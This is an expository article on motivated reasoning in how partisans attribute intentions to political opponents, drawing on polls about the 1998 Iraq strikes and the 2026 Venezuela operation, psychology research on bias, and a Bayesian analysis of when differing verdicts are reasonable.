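# Motivated reasoning about the intentions of political opponents

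## What it means to judge an opponent's intentions

People who follow politics regularly explain why the other side acts as it does, and their explanations are often unflattering. They may see an act as well meant when their own side does it and as ill meant when the other side does. One possible cause is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning influenced by the conclusion a person wants to reach as well as by the evidence. Another is that people begin with different beliefs about a politician, which can lead them to disagree about the politician's intentions without either of them reasoning badly.

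In January 2026 a US military operation in Venezuela captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. The polling company YouGov (2026) then gave Americans eight possible reasons for the operation and asked them to mark all that they thought applied. Among Democrats, 75% marked access to oil and 54% marked distracting Americans from domestic issues, compared with 48% and 8% of Republicans. Republicans mostly marked stopping drug trafficking (67%) and removing a corrupt leader (66%), compared with 13% and 24% of Democrats.

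The parties' roles were reversed in December 1998, when President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, ordered air strikes on Iraq just before the House of Representatives was due to debate his impeachment. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Tom DeLay, the third-ranking House Republican, said there were "too many questions that need to be answered". In a CBS News poll of 413 adults on the day the strikes began, 43% of those who wanted Clinton impeached thought the timing had more to do with the impeachment vote than with Iraq's conduct, compared with 18% of those who opposed impeachment. Large majorities of both groups favoured the strikes, so they disagreed about the president's reasons but hardly at all about the policy. In 2026 Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the policy too, with 70% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats telling YouGov that the Venezuela operation was the right decision.

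An *intention* is what a person is trying to bring about by an act. A *motive* is the reason or feeling behind that aim, such as care, gain or hatred. Two officials may both intend to remove a foreign ruler, one out of concern for the ruler's people and the other out of ambition. An *attribution* is an observer's explanation of someone's behaviour, including the motive the observer assigns to it. The poll figures above are all attributions. They show what Americans believed about two presidents, but they do not show what either president wanted.

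People act in *good faith* when they act or argue from the aims and beliefs they profess, and in *bad faith* when they profess one aim or belief while acting on another that they hide. An official who openly calls for seizing another country's oil, and then tries to do it, is acting in good faith even if the aim is bad. A Republican who marked "access to oil" in the Venezuela poll was therefore not necessarily accusing anyone, since 51% of Republicans in the same poll supported taking the country's oil and 20% opposed it. Distraction is a clearer accusation. In YouGov's *U.S. Intervention in Venezuela* (2026), a survey of 1,097 adult citizens, 56% said that distracting Americans from domestic politics never justifies a military intervention, the highest such figure for any of eight goals.

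### Four charges

Suppose a legislator votes for a war that goes badly. A critic can bring four different charges:

- The legislator was *mistaken*: the vote rested on a false belief that a sensible person could have held at the time.
- The legislator was *stupid*: the evidence was plain, and the legislator could not or would not follow it.
- The legislator was *self-interested*: the vote served a career, a donor or a party, whatever it did to anyone else.
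- The legislator was *malicious*: the harm was part of what the legislator wanted.

Each charge needs its own evidence. Proof that the war went badly supports only the first, and does not fully establish it, since a good decision can turn out badly. Proof that the legislator gained from the war shows that self-interest was possible, but not that the gain decided the vote. Bad faith also needs separate evidence, because self-interested or malicious politicians may be open about their motives.

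A politician can also do harm sincerely or make a correct decision out of self-interest. In August 1998, after the bombing of two US embassies in East Africa, Clinton ordered missile strikes on training camps in Afghanistan and on a factory in Sudan that he described as a suspected chemical weapons plant. Three days earlier, he had admitted his relationship with the former White House intern Monica Lewinsky. The factory made medicines, and the alleged tie to al-Qaeda "proved untrue", according to The Nation's *The US Bombs a Suspected Qaeda-Run Chemical Plant in Sudan*. The article also notes that Christopher Hitchens, a columnist for the magazine, attributed the strike to cynicism. If Clinton believed the intelligence, he was sincere and did harm, but we can't tell from the error about the factory whether he was sincere or cynical.

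Even if Clinton welcomed the distraction from the scandal, the strikes on the Afghan camps could still have been justified. One respondent quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Raids Get Broad Support; Clinton Issues Not Significant* thought the strikes were at least partly a result of the scandal and also thought they were appropriate. In the newspaper's poll of 895 adults, 6% said that diverting attention was Clinton's sole purpose, 32% said it was part of his motivation alongside legitimate factors, and 59% said the affair had nothing to do with it. If respondents had been forced to choose between a noble motive and a base one, the results would not have shown the middle group.

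People often judge their political opponents to be stupid or immoral rather than mistaken. The essay *Stupidity, Immorality, and Political Differences* sets out the reasoning. If my view is both correct and obvious, then anyone who rejects it either cannot see what is obvious or sees it and wants the bad result. Psychologists call the underlying assumption, that one sees things as they are, naive realism. The weak premise is that my view is obvious. If it isn't, an opponent can simply be mistaken.

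Journalists use the same two explanations when they write that an opponent "didn't know or didn't care". *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) found writers using the phrase against both American parties. Its 481 American participants rated how many liberals and how many conservatives fitted twelve unflattering descriptions, six about intelligence and six about morality, on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). On average, they rated opponents 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality, and their own side 2.75 and 2.46. Liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern, and their answers about opponents fitted separate scales for unintelligence and immorality better than a single scale of dislike.

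People distinguish to some degree between calling their opponents immoral and calling them unintelligent, but which charge they make more often seems to depend on the question. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, which Hartman and colleagues cite, 55% of Republicans said Democrats were more immoral than the average American and 36% said they were more unintelligent. Among Democrats, 47% said Republicans were more immoral and 38% said they were more unintelligent. The morality scale that Hartman and colleagues used combines "don't care about others" with "have bad intentions", so it doesn't distinguish a charge of selfishness from a charge of malice.

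### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Accuracy goals usually make people take more care. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, participants judging a simulated murder trial were less biased toward the evidence they saw first if they expected to have to justify their verdict.

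People with directional goals want to reach a particular conclusion, but in Kunda's account they accept it only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The bias enters as they build the case, because they search memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion and do not notice that a different wish would have brought up different material. They therefore keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two other psychologists, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

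An experiment by Kunda and two colleagues shows that people's wishes can change how they see themselves, but only within the bounds of what they already know about themselves. The researchers led some participants to think that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts described themselves as more extraverted when they had been led to see extraversion as the better trait. In every condition, though, the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

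Kunda also suggested that a wish may affect only which question people ask, and that ordinary habits of thought then lead them to the answer they wanted. People testing an idea tend to look for instances that fit it. In a study by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor, participants read a long description of a person and some days later judged whether that person suited a job. Those considering a job for an extravert recalled more extraverted behaviour, and those considering a job for an introvert recalled more introverted behaviour. In the case of the Iraq strikes, a critic who asks "Did he do this to save himself?" will recall the scandal and the timing of the strikes. A supporter who asks "Did he do this because of Iraq?" will recall Iraq's defiance of weapons inspectors, and everything the two recall may be true.

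Motivated reasoners believe their conclusions, whereas liars act in bad faith by professing what they do not believe. Motivated reasoning also differs from ignorance, which learning the missing fact will normally fix. Motivated reasoners may already know the fact but fail to recall it, or they may hold it to a stricter test than they apply to welcome facts. When Kunda and a colleague gave people an article about caffeine and disease, those whose own habits made its conclusion unwelcome listed fewer strengths in the research, though they still distinguished its stronger parts from its weaker ones. Good will alone is not much of a remedy. In another experiment, telling people to be unbiased did not stop them from judging unwelcome research more harshly, but asking them what they would have thought if the results had come out the other way did.

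A person who wrongly accuses an opponent of bad faith may be sincere. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that careful thinkers are also prone to motivated reasoning. He adds that learning about it doesn't make people humbler if they see it only in those who disagree with them.

### What remains unsettled

Kunda was answering a serious objection from critics in the 1970s, who had argued that people reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they want to reach them. Kunda's best reply came from experiments in which people agreed to argue against their own views and afterwards shifted toward the position they had argued. A tranquillizer that suppressed their bodily arousal also prevented the shift, which is hard to explain if beliefs alone caused it.

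The objection still applies to most individual studies. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, regard the basic effect as robust across many topics and designs but leave three questions open. One is what triggers the effect. The leading candidate is a threat to a person's identity, including partisan identity, but researchers disagree on whether smaller wishes, such as wanting to keep enjoying coffee, can trigger it without such a threat.

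It is also unclear how motivated reasoning operates. Kunda gave biased memory search a central role, but the meta-analysis that Hutmacher and colleagues cite found only a small overall tendency to remember information better when it fits one's views, and results varied widely between studies. There is clearer evidence that people evaluate unwelcome information more harshly. It is not known whether they apply different standards to it or just think harder about what they dislike.

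Whether a biased-looking judgement comes from a wish matters most when people judge opponents, but it is hard to tell because partisans' wishes and prior beliefs usually point the same way. A Democrat who suspects a Republican president may want the suspicion to be true, or may have reached it from the president's earlier conduct, and would give a pollster the same answer either way. One recent experiment tried to distinguish the two. Participants stated separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the quality of an invented study, in some cases without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias. Some doubt remains, since people may believe a policy works because they want it to.

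Scholars also disagree about whether such a bias is irrational. Some philosophers and psychologists argue, often in terms of Bayesian updating, that people with well-founded views should look harder at evidence against those views. Others reply that the quality of evidence does not depend on whose views it supports. Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that experiments cannot settle which standard is right, and they ask researchers to state which one they are using.

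### Why intentions are fertile ground

Motivated reasoning appears to be strongest when information is ambiguous, and information about intentions nearly always is. Observers cannot see an intention directly, so they infer it from words, acts, timing and likely gain, which rarely fit only one explanation. A president might order a military strike on the eve of an impeachment debate to distract from it, or because a crisis happened to peak that week. Kunda described a limit on motivated reasoning, which is that people need a case that looks reasonable. That limit is loose here because most people can find respectable grounds for the motive they already suspect.

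Judgments about intentions matter because blame depends on them. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, give the example of a man who interrupts a woman in conversation. An onlooker may blame him for thinking that women do not deserve respect, but the blame fades when the onlooker learns that he is deaf in one ear and did not realise she was speaking. The onlooker's view of his state of mind has changed, although his action is the same.

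Alam and Gill argue that political blame relies on inferred states of mind even more than blame between acquaintances does. An opposing party has tens of millions of supporters, and any one citizen sees very few of them do anything. Instead, the citizen sees posts, polls, videos and opinion pieces, which are evidence of what people think. Citizens also reasonably want to know what the other side will do with power, and they use its intentions as a guide, so a mistaken attribution can make an opponent's future conduct look more dangerous than it is.

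### What each kind of evidence can answer

The Venezuela and Iraq polls show that rival camps assigned different motives to the same act. The polls cannot show whether the difference came from wishes or beliefs, or which camp judged better. Answering those questions takes several kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Formal theory | When should two fair-minded observers reach different verdicts on the same act? |
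| Label-swap experiments, in which everyone reads about the same act and only the actor's group changes | Does the actor's side alter the judgement when nothing else differs? |
| Rating studies | Which motives do people assign to each side, and do they match the motives that side reports? |
| Experiments that supply information or reward accuracy | Do people revise an attribution, or were some of them only cheering for their side? |
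| Polls over time | Do verdicts on a leader shift with events, or with whose party holds power? |
| Historical cases with private records | Did observers at the time read their adversary correctly? |
| Current disputes, such as the one over AI policy | What grounds do accusers give for a hidden motive, and do they apply the same test to their allies? |

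## Why camps might read intentions differently: the proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why rival camps assign different motives to the same act. In some explanations, people want to believe the worst of the other side, which is motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense. In others, they make a mistake they could make about anyone, or draw a fair conclusion from what they already believe. Several of these causes may affect the same person, so it helps to look for predictions unique to each.

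### Defending one's own party

According to social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. In Tajfel's experiments, researchers put people into groups on trivial grounds, such as a tendency to overestimate the number of dots in a picture. Members still judged their own group more favourably than the other.

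Under this theory, a voter who comes to think of herself as a Democrat or a Republican would see the party's reputation as partly her own and want it to compare well with its rival's. As Alam and Gill point out, moral character weighs heavily in how people evaluate a group, so believing that the rival acts from greed or spite would be an effective way to make her own party look better. When an act could have either a good or a bad motive, she would pick the one that favours her side.

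Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012), in *Affect, Not Ideology*, argued that American parties had become groups of this kind. Between 1988 and 2008, partisans' average rating of the opposing party on a 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) scale fell by about 15 points, while their rating of their own party stayed near 70. Their ratings of "liberals" and "conservatives" hardly changed, which suggests that the hostility was more about party than ideology. The share of American partisans who called the other party's supporters selfish rose from 21% in 1960 to 47% in 2008, while the British share went from 29% to 28%. The 1960 interviews were face to face and the later survey was online, but that was true in both countries, so it can't easily explain a rise in only one of them.

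Clark, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tribalism is Human Nature*, give two reasons why wanting to defend a group would change what people sincerely believe. Stating a belief signals loyalty, and people argue better for their side when they believe its case. Clark and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when an ambiguous question is also a moral one, as questions about an opponent's motives often are. They also expect liberals and conservatives to be about equally biased, and cite a meta-analysis of 51 experiments in which both groups favoured information that suited their views to nearly the same degree. That result fits their claim that people evolved to be loyal to groups, but it would also fit almost any account in which both camps share the same psychology.

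### Party or policy?

The main alternative is that people dislike their opponents for what they stand for. Even without party loyalty, a voter who thinks a policy will hurt the poor may infer that its supporters don't care about the poor. In the surveys that Iyengar and colleagues used, views on social welfare predicted how strongly partisans preferred their own party, while views on cultural issues such as abortion did not. They concluded that policy played only a small part. But the effect of welfare views was about as large as the difference between weak and strong partisans, so policy may still explain a fair amount of that preference.

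The effects of party and policy views are hard to separate because people can guess someone's views from their party. In *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, Orr and Huber (2020) asked respondents how warmly they felt toward fictional people whose party and policy views were varied at random. Knowing a person's policy views reduced the effect of party by more than half, while knowing the party reduced the effect of policy views only slightly.

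Because a policy view can also reveal a person's party, Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, compared branded policies, which people associate with one party, with unbranded ones. Branded views nearly eliminated the party label's effect on dislike, while unbranded views reduced it by only about a third. When the researchers randomly tied an unbranded view to a party, it had a similar effect to a branded one. They concluded that party identity was the main source of the dislike, and that people cared about many policies because a person's views on them showed which side that person was on.

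Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023) disagreed in *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?*, arguing that we would also expect the earlier results if people cared only about policy, because researchers can hardly change beliefs about someone's party without changing beliefs about that person's policies. When loyalty and policy conflicted, partisans cared much more about policy.

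An experiment across ten Western publics also provides direct evidence that policy disputes cause distrust. In *Beyond Observational Relationships*, Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025) prompted some people to discuss economic or cultural debates and gave others a non-political prompt. Those who discussed the debates then trusted supporters of other parties less. The effect was much larger among people who brought up immigration, mainly on the right.

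To separate the effects of party and opinion, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American adults discuss an issue of their choice with an AI chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with participants whose chatbot posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them, those who chatted with an opponent who agreed felt about 4 points warmer toward the other party, and those who chatted with a member of their own party who disagreed felt about 2 points cooler toward their own. So feelings about a party depend partly on what people expect its members to think. Almost all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later.

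The simplest version of the identity account, in which the most attached partisans are the most hostile, is poorly supported. *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) found in a 2024 survey of 1,003 Americans that strength of partisanship correlated only weakly, at 0.11 to 0.15, with three measures of hostility toward the other party. Among strong partisans, those with stronger ideological and issue positions were more hostile.

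Policy disagreement clearly contributes to dislike, but researchers still dispute how much party identity adds. Most of this work measured warmth, trust or willingness to mix socially. It applies to judgements of intention only if people who dislike an opponent also assume worse motives, which is plausible but a separate claim. A more direct test would show people an act by a politician whose policy views they know and share, and vary only the politician's party.

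### Seeing plainly

Naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are, can lead people to accuse opponents of bad faith even when they have no wish to defend a group. According to the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward, people expect others who are reasonable and have the same facts to agree with them. If someone disagrees, they conclude that the person lacks the facts, can't reason from them, or has a bias such as ideology or self-interest. If the person still disagrees after hearing the facts, stupidity and bias are the remaining explanations, and people may settle on a hidden motive if the person is obviously clever.

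People also see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which makes this worse. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this tendency the *bias blind spot*. Since motivated reasoners don't notice how their wishes affect their reasoning, someone who looks inward for bias will usually find none and take this as proof of fairness. Clark and colleagues suggest that social scientists, most of whom are liberal, may have made the same error by concentrating on explaining conservatives' biases.

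If naive realism is the cause, people should also accuse members of their own camp of ulterior motives. University of Waterloo psychologists make this argument in *Ideological authenticity and the dynamics of suspicion* (2023), a review of research on how people judge whether others' convictions are sincere. Members of a movement may share an ideal but disagree about how to act on it. Each faction underestimates how much interpretation it takes to turn the ideal into a plan, so it sees the other as resisting the obvious and suspects an ulterior motive. The psychologists' main historical example is the French Revolution, whose leaders came to search one another for signs of false allegiance. The example also fits other causes, since France was at war and many people had real reasons to fake their loyalty.

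The 1998 strikes on Iraq don't fit this account well, because the two camps agreed about the policy and still suspected different motives. If the suspicion came from seeing the other side reject an obvious truth, that truth was about impeachment, not Iraq.

### Reading character from behaviour

People also tend to take someone's behavior as a sign of what that person is like, even when the situation required the behavior. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. The best-known demonstration is Jones and Harris's *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967).

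They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer to an exam question. The essay either defended or criticised Castro. They told some students that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that the exam question had assigned one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable).

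| Writer's situation | Estimate after a pro-Castro essay | Estimate after an anti-Castro essay |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose a side | 59.62 | 17.38 |
| Told which side to take | 44.10 | 22.87 |

Participants did allow for the instructions, since the gap between the two estimates was much smaller when the writer had no choice. But the gap was still more than 21 points, and it should have been close to zero if they had inferred nothing about the writer's views from the essay's direction.

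Participants may have misunderstood the instructions, so a second experiment presented the essays as opening statements for a college debate, where people often argue for things they don't believe. Some participants first had to write a statement for an assigned side themselves. A gap of about 18 points remained, even though participants who read an assigned pro-Castro statement rated the writer's freedom at about 2, where 7 meant complete freedom. A third experiment produced the same pattern with recorded speeches on racial segregation, for which the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments.

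This may not be an error, or at least not a large one. Jones and Harris noted that the writers still chose their own arguments, and a fluent defence of Castro may be some evidence of sympathy for him. Forsyth, in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, adds that people may assume few situations remove all freedom of choice. On that assumption, a writer who really objected could have refused.

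Politicians often act under instructions or pressure. A legislator may vote for a bill because party leaders demanded it or in exchange for support on another bill. An observer who reads the vote as a sign of character will mistake a bargain for malice or indifference. But reading votes this way would also lead people to misread their own side, and to give it too much credit for popular votes. It can explain a difference between camps only if something else is also true, for example that people know more about the pressures on their own party's politicians or look harder for them.

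Jones and Harris found a hint that people also draw on their own opinions when judging someone else's. When an essay took one side but the instructions suggested that it might not be sincere, participants more favourable to Castro judged the writer more favourable too. The pattern appeared in the first two experiments, but in groups of ten and seven people, and it disappeared among those who had first written an assigned pro-Castro statement. The finding is a reason to look for the effect in politics but doesn't prove that it occurs there.

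### Suspicion of gain

Readers of the Castro essays took words too much at face value. Steven Fein and other psychologists studied when people do the opposite. In one study described in the Waterloo review, people read an opinion that matched the views of someone with power over its author. They suspected that the author was trying to please that person and doubted that the opinion was sincere. Fein later found that noticing one possible ulterior motive makes people watch more generally for signs that someone's actions don't match their beliefs.

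An observer who notices that a politician stands to gain will therefore question the politician's stated reason, and then look for further evidence of pretence. The observer will usually find some, since nearly every political act can win votes, money or attention. Even a position that brings no obvious benefit can look suspicious. In one study in the review, people were more likely to suspect cisgender colleagues than trans colleagues of sharing their pronouns at work to improve their reputation.

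Suspicion can also be accurate. People of colour who were more suspicious of white people's unprejudiced behaviour were better at spotting white people's fake smiles. Asking who benefits is a sensible first step in judging an official's motives.

Like the habit of reading character from behaviour, suspicion should apply to both sides. A president who bombs a country on the eve of an impeachment debate stands to gain whichever party he belongs to. The camps would differ if people noticed such gains mainly in opponents, and party identity could cause that selective attention. If people are suspicious of gains, they should also trust a politician more when he loses something by acting, and the Waterloo psychologists argue that people do treat sacrifice as a sign of real commitment.

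### Blame

Alam and Gill describe partisan animosity as blame, meaning a hostile attitude toward people one sees as having done or thought something wrong. An observer who sees such a wrong judges whether the other side meant it, for what reasons, whether it could have done otherwise, and whether the wrong reflects bad character. Harsher judgments produce more intense blame. People can also skip these judgments and become hostile because of what they already think of the other side.

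Two camps could judge intentions by the same rules and still reach different verdicts, because they see different acts as wrong. Alam and Gill draw on research on moral values in which liberals give more weight than conservatives to harm and unfairness, and conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals will therefore tend to blame conservatives for lacking compassion, while conservatives will tend to blame liberals for lacking respect for the nation.

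Earlier impressions may then shape later ones. In one experiment that Alam and Gill review, participants read about a woman whose dogs escaped from a fenced yard and killed a child, and they held her more responsible when the description made her unlikeable. This looks like bias, but some psychologists reply that a disagreeable person might well have taken less care with the fence. The same dispute arises when partisans assume that a politician they distrust intended the harm a policy caused.

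Wishes can also affect blame. Another experiment asked participants to argue as prosecutors or defenders in the case of Robert Harris, who had murdered two people. The researchers then told them the role play was over and asked for their own opinions. Former defenders blamed Harris less than former prosecutors did, but only if they had read about his brutal childhood. This fits Kunda's account, in which wishes affect judgment when people have material to build a case from.

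Alam and Gill also argue that blame may create party loyalty as well as follow from it. For example, a citizen with no party who sees immigration raids as cruel might come to blame Republicans for them and start to think of herself as a Democrat. Alam and Gill know of no research that has tested this. The experiments on the dog owner and on Harris did not concern parties, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to groups of millions. If blame is the cause, evidence that a harm was unintended or unavoidable should soften the judgement even when party and policy stay the same, so Alam and Gill look for remedies in such evidence.

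### Perceived threat

Bankert and Zingher draw on the psychologist Marilynn Brewer, who concluded that attachment to one's own group does not by itself produce hostility toward others. Hostility usually requires another factor, such as a perceived threat, competition for status, or a belief that one group can gain only if the other loses. All of these are often present in American politics.

Under this hypothesis, people who expect the other side to harm them are cautious about its intentions. They assume the worst when the evidence is unclear because trusting a hostile opponent could harm them badly, while distrusting a harmless one seems to do less harm. They don't have to enjoy believing it. If the hypothesis is right, they should judge the same opponent's motives more harshly when it is about to win power and less harshly once it has lost.

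The evidence that feeling threatened makes people see malice in their opponents is mixed. Iyengar and colleagues found that partisans' feelings about the two parties moved further apart during the 2008 presidential campaign, and about twice as fast in the most contested states. But campaigns also remind people of their party and expose them to attack advertisements, so identity and hostile messages could explain the same trend. In 1984, Republicans rated Democrats more coldly after winning the presidential election than before it, although winning might be expected to make them feel less threatened and therefore warmer. Both results concern ratings of warmth, not motives, so neither tests the hypothesis directly. The effect may also run the other way, because people who already think their opponents malicious have reason to feel threatened by them. To find out which comes first, researchers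 would have to change the level of threat and then ask about intentions.

### How to tell the causes apart

| Proposed cause | How it would lead to a darker view of the other side | Prediction that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan identity | People want their own party to compare well with its rival | Changing only the actor's party changes the judgement, even when observers know and share the actor's policy views |
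| Policy disagreement | People infer bad aims from support for a policy they think harmful | The gap mostly closes when observers learn that the actor shares their policy views |
| Naive realism and the bias blind spot | People think the truth is plain, so those who reject it must be biased | Members of the same party also suspect one another when they disagree about something that seems obvious |
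| Reading character from behaviour | People overlook the pressures on the actor | People make the same mistake about their own side unless they know more about the pressures on it |
| Suspicion of gain | People who notice a possible benefit stop believing the stated reason | Trust falls when the actor gains and rises when the act is costly, whatever the party |
| Blame | People see a wrong and infer bad aims or character | Evidence that the harm was unintended or forced softens the judgement, with party and policy unchanged |
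| Perceived threat | People who expect harm assume hostile aims to be safe | Judgements darken when the other side gains power and ease when it loses |

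## When different verdicts on the same act are reasonable

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how two camps can reason soundly and still reach opposite verdicts on a politician. It also shows where a wish could distort the revision, and why an outsider would struggle to tell whether one had.

### Two observers and one act

Suppose, for simplicity, that a politician is acting either in good faith or in bad faith. An observer's *prior* is the probability the observer gives to good faith before seeing an act, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of good faith are its probability divided by the probability of bad faith, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. In this form the rule is:

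posterior odds of good faith = prior odds of good faith × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the politician is in good faith, divided by its probability if the politician is in bad faith. A ratio above 1 raises trust, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

An ally of the politician starts with a 0.8 probability that the politician is acting in good faith, and a critic starts with 0.3. The politician then does something ambiguous, such as postponing a promised inquiry. Both think a politician in good faith would do this with probability 0.4 and one in bad faith with probability 0.6, so each multiplies their odds of good faith by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The ally's odds fall from 4 to 8/3, a probability of about 0.73. The critic's odds fall from 3/7 to 2/7, a probability of about 0.22.

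The critic and the ally have seen the same act, interpreted it the same way and lowered their trust. They would still give a pollster opposite answers, entirely because their priors differ. Those priors may be well founded, since the critic may remember broken promises that the ally never heard about.

Now suppose each of them distorts the ratio. The ally decides that anyone would have postponed the inquiry, uses a ratio of 1 and stays at a 0.8 probability of good faith. The critic decides that postponement is three times as likely under bad faith, uses a ratio of 1/3 and falls to 0.125.

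| | Ally | Critic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After the act, both using 2/3 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| After the act, each bending the ratio | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.675 |

Motivated reasoning widens the disagreement, but about three-quarters of the final gap would have existed without it. A poll taken after the act would measure only the final gap.

People can also honestly disagree about the likelihood ratio, because it depends on what they believe about how politicians of each kind behave. For example, the ally may know that lawyers advised the delay, and the critic may know that the same politician once buried another inquiry by postponing it.

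### A concession that changes nothing

Suppose the politician now concedes something the critic has long demanded, such as the release of some documents. The critic thinks a politician in good faith would do this with probability 0.6 and one in bad faith with probability 0.2. Because the concession is three times as likely under good faith, the critic's odds of good faith rise from 3/7 to 9/7. The probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.56, so the critic now thinks good faith slightly more likely than not.

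But the critic may believe that ill-meaning politicians concede as often as well-meaning ones when they are weak, and that this one is weak. The probability of the concession is then 0.6 either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the critic's estimate stays at 0.3.

A person can hold this belief honestly. Politicians do give way because they have no choice, and a critic who has seen it happen has reason to expect it again. But if the critic explains every friendly act this way, each one has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the critic will still be at 0.3 after a hundred concessions, whatever the politician's real aims. The critic has applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet no friendly act could reveal that the prior was wrong. The inherent bad faith model, which political scientists have attributed to the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles in his judgements of the Soviet Union, works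 like this.

Bayes' rule still constrains such a critic. If politicians in good and bad faith concede equally often, they must also refuse equally often, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 too. On the critic's original figures, a refusal has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, a ratio of 1/2, and would lower the critic's probability of good faith from 0.3 to about 0.18. A critic who attributes a concession to weakness but would have counted a refusal as a sign of bad faith is using two incompatible sets of probabilities, and can only become more distrustful. An ally who attributes concessions to generosity and refusals to principle makes the same mistake in the other direction.

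It is worth asking people what they would have concluded if the politician had done the opposite. People also judged unwelcome research more fairly when they considered the opposite outcome.

The critic also needs separate evidence that the politician is weak. Suppose the critic thinks there is an even chance of weakness, and that ill-meaning politicians concede with probability 0.6 when weak and 0.2 otherwise. The average is then 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, and the critic's estimate that the politician means well rises to about 0.39. A lost vote or a court order would be a reason to put the chance of weakness higher. The concession alone is a poor reason, since the critic would be assuming weakness in order to explain it.

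### The problem of proof

If fair-minded observers can reach different verdicts on the same act, disagreement alone does not show that anyone is biased. Political scientists have argued over this for decades, mostly about policies and presidents' performance and seldom about motives, but the same logic applies.

Many researchers once assumed that people who reason well must come to agree as evidence accumulates. Bullock (2007), in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, traced this assumption to one popular model. In his example, a voter learning how honest a politician is averages their old estimate with the latest message, weighting each by how precise they think it is, so a tabloid rumour counts for little. People in this model always become more certain, and their estimates always move closer together. Other models that follow Bayes' rule just as strictly allow estimates to move apart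 and surprising news to make people less certain.

Bullock's conditions for agreement require people to see the same evidence and interpret it in the same way. The thing they are judging must also stay constant, and the evidence must be strong enough to outweigh their initial beliefs. Judgements of intention rarely meet any of these conditions. Partisans follow different news sources, and a president's motives may change between terms. Bullock also proved that when the quality being judged changes over time, people who see the same messages and interpret them identically can temporarily move further apart before they converge.

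Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from the same polls. Republicans' and Democrats' approval of presidents tends to rise and fall together while the gap between them persists, like the views of the ally and the critic above. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, developed a model that covers both biased and unbiased learning, and took the parallel movement as a sign that many people learn without partisan bias. The political scientist Larry Bartels took it as a sign of bias, arguing that unbiased learners would have converged. Bullock, in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion*, later concluded that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

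Unequal verdicts are not enough to show motivated reasoning. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that showing that people weigh the same piece of evidence differently is not enough either. They compare two people who dismiss a scientific report on global warming. One dismisses it because it contradicts what she believes, which is motivated reasoning. The other wants the right answer but distrusts climate scientists. Both give the same response to a survey. They call this the problem of observational equivalence, meaning that two different processes produce the same observable result.

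They add that distrust often comes from suspecting an ulterior motive. Interested parties have reason to portray scientists as neutral when the findings suit them and as chasing grants when the findings don't, so people who hear different portrayals end up with different levels of trust. A listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposed interests may even reasonably infer that the speaker's advice is bad for the listener, and so move in the opposite direction from the message.

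Druckman and McGrath would separate the two readers by asking why evidence is being discounted. An accuracy-seeking person may discount evidence because of other beliefs, such as a low opinion of the source, but not because it contradicts the belief in question. This distinction is hard to apply when judging whether a politician means well, because much of the evidence is what the politician says, and the observer's opinion of the source is then the belief in question. A critic who discounts a politician's assurances because the politician seems dishonest may be reasoning well, although discounting evidence because of the belief in question would look like bias in a judgement about the climate.

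Experiments can also fail to separate motivated reasoning from differences in prior belief. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard designs. In one, researchers give everyone the same information but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's side. In the other, they vary which party endorses a policy. Either change affects both what participants would like to conclude and how well the information fits what they already believe. Label-swap experiments have the same difficulty, because changing an actor's party changes both what partisans hope about the actor and what they have grounds to expect.

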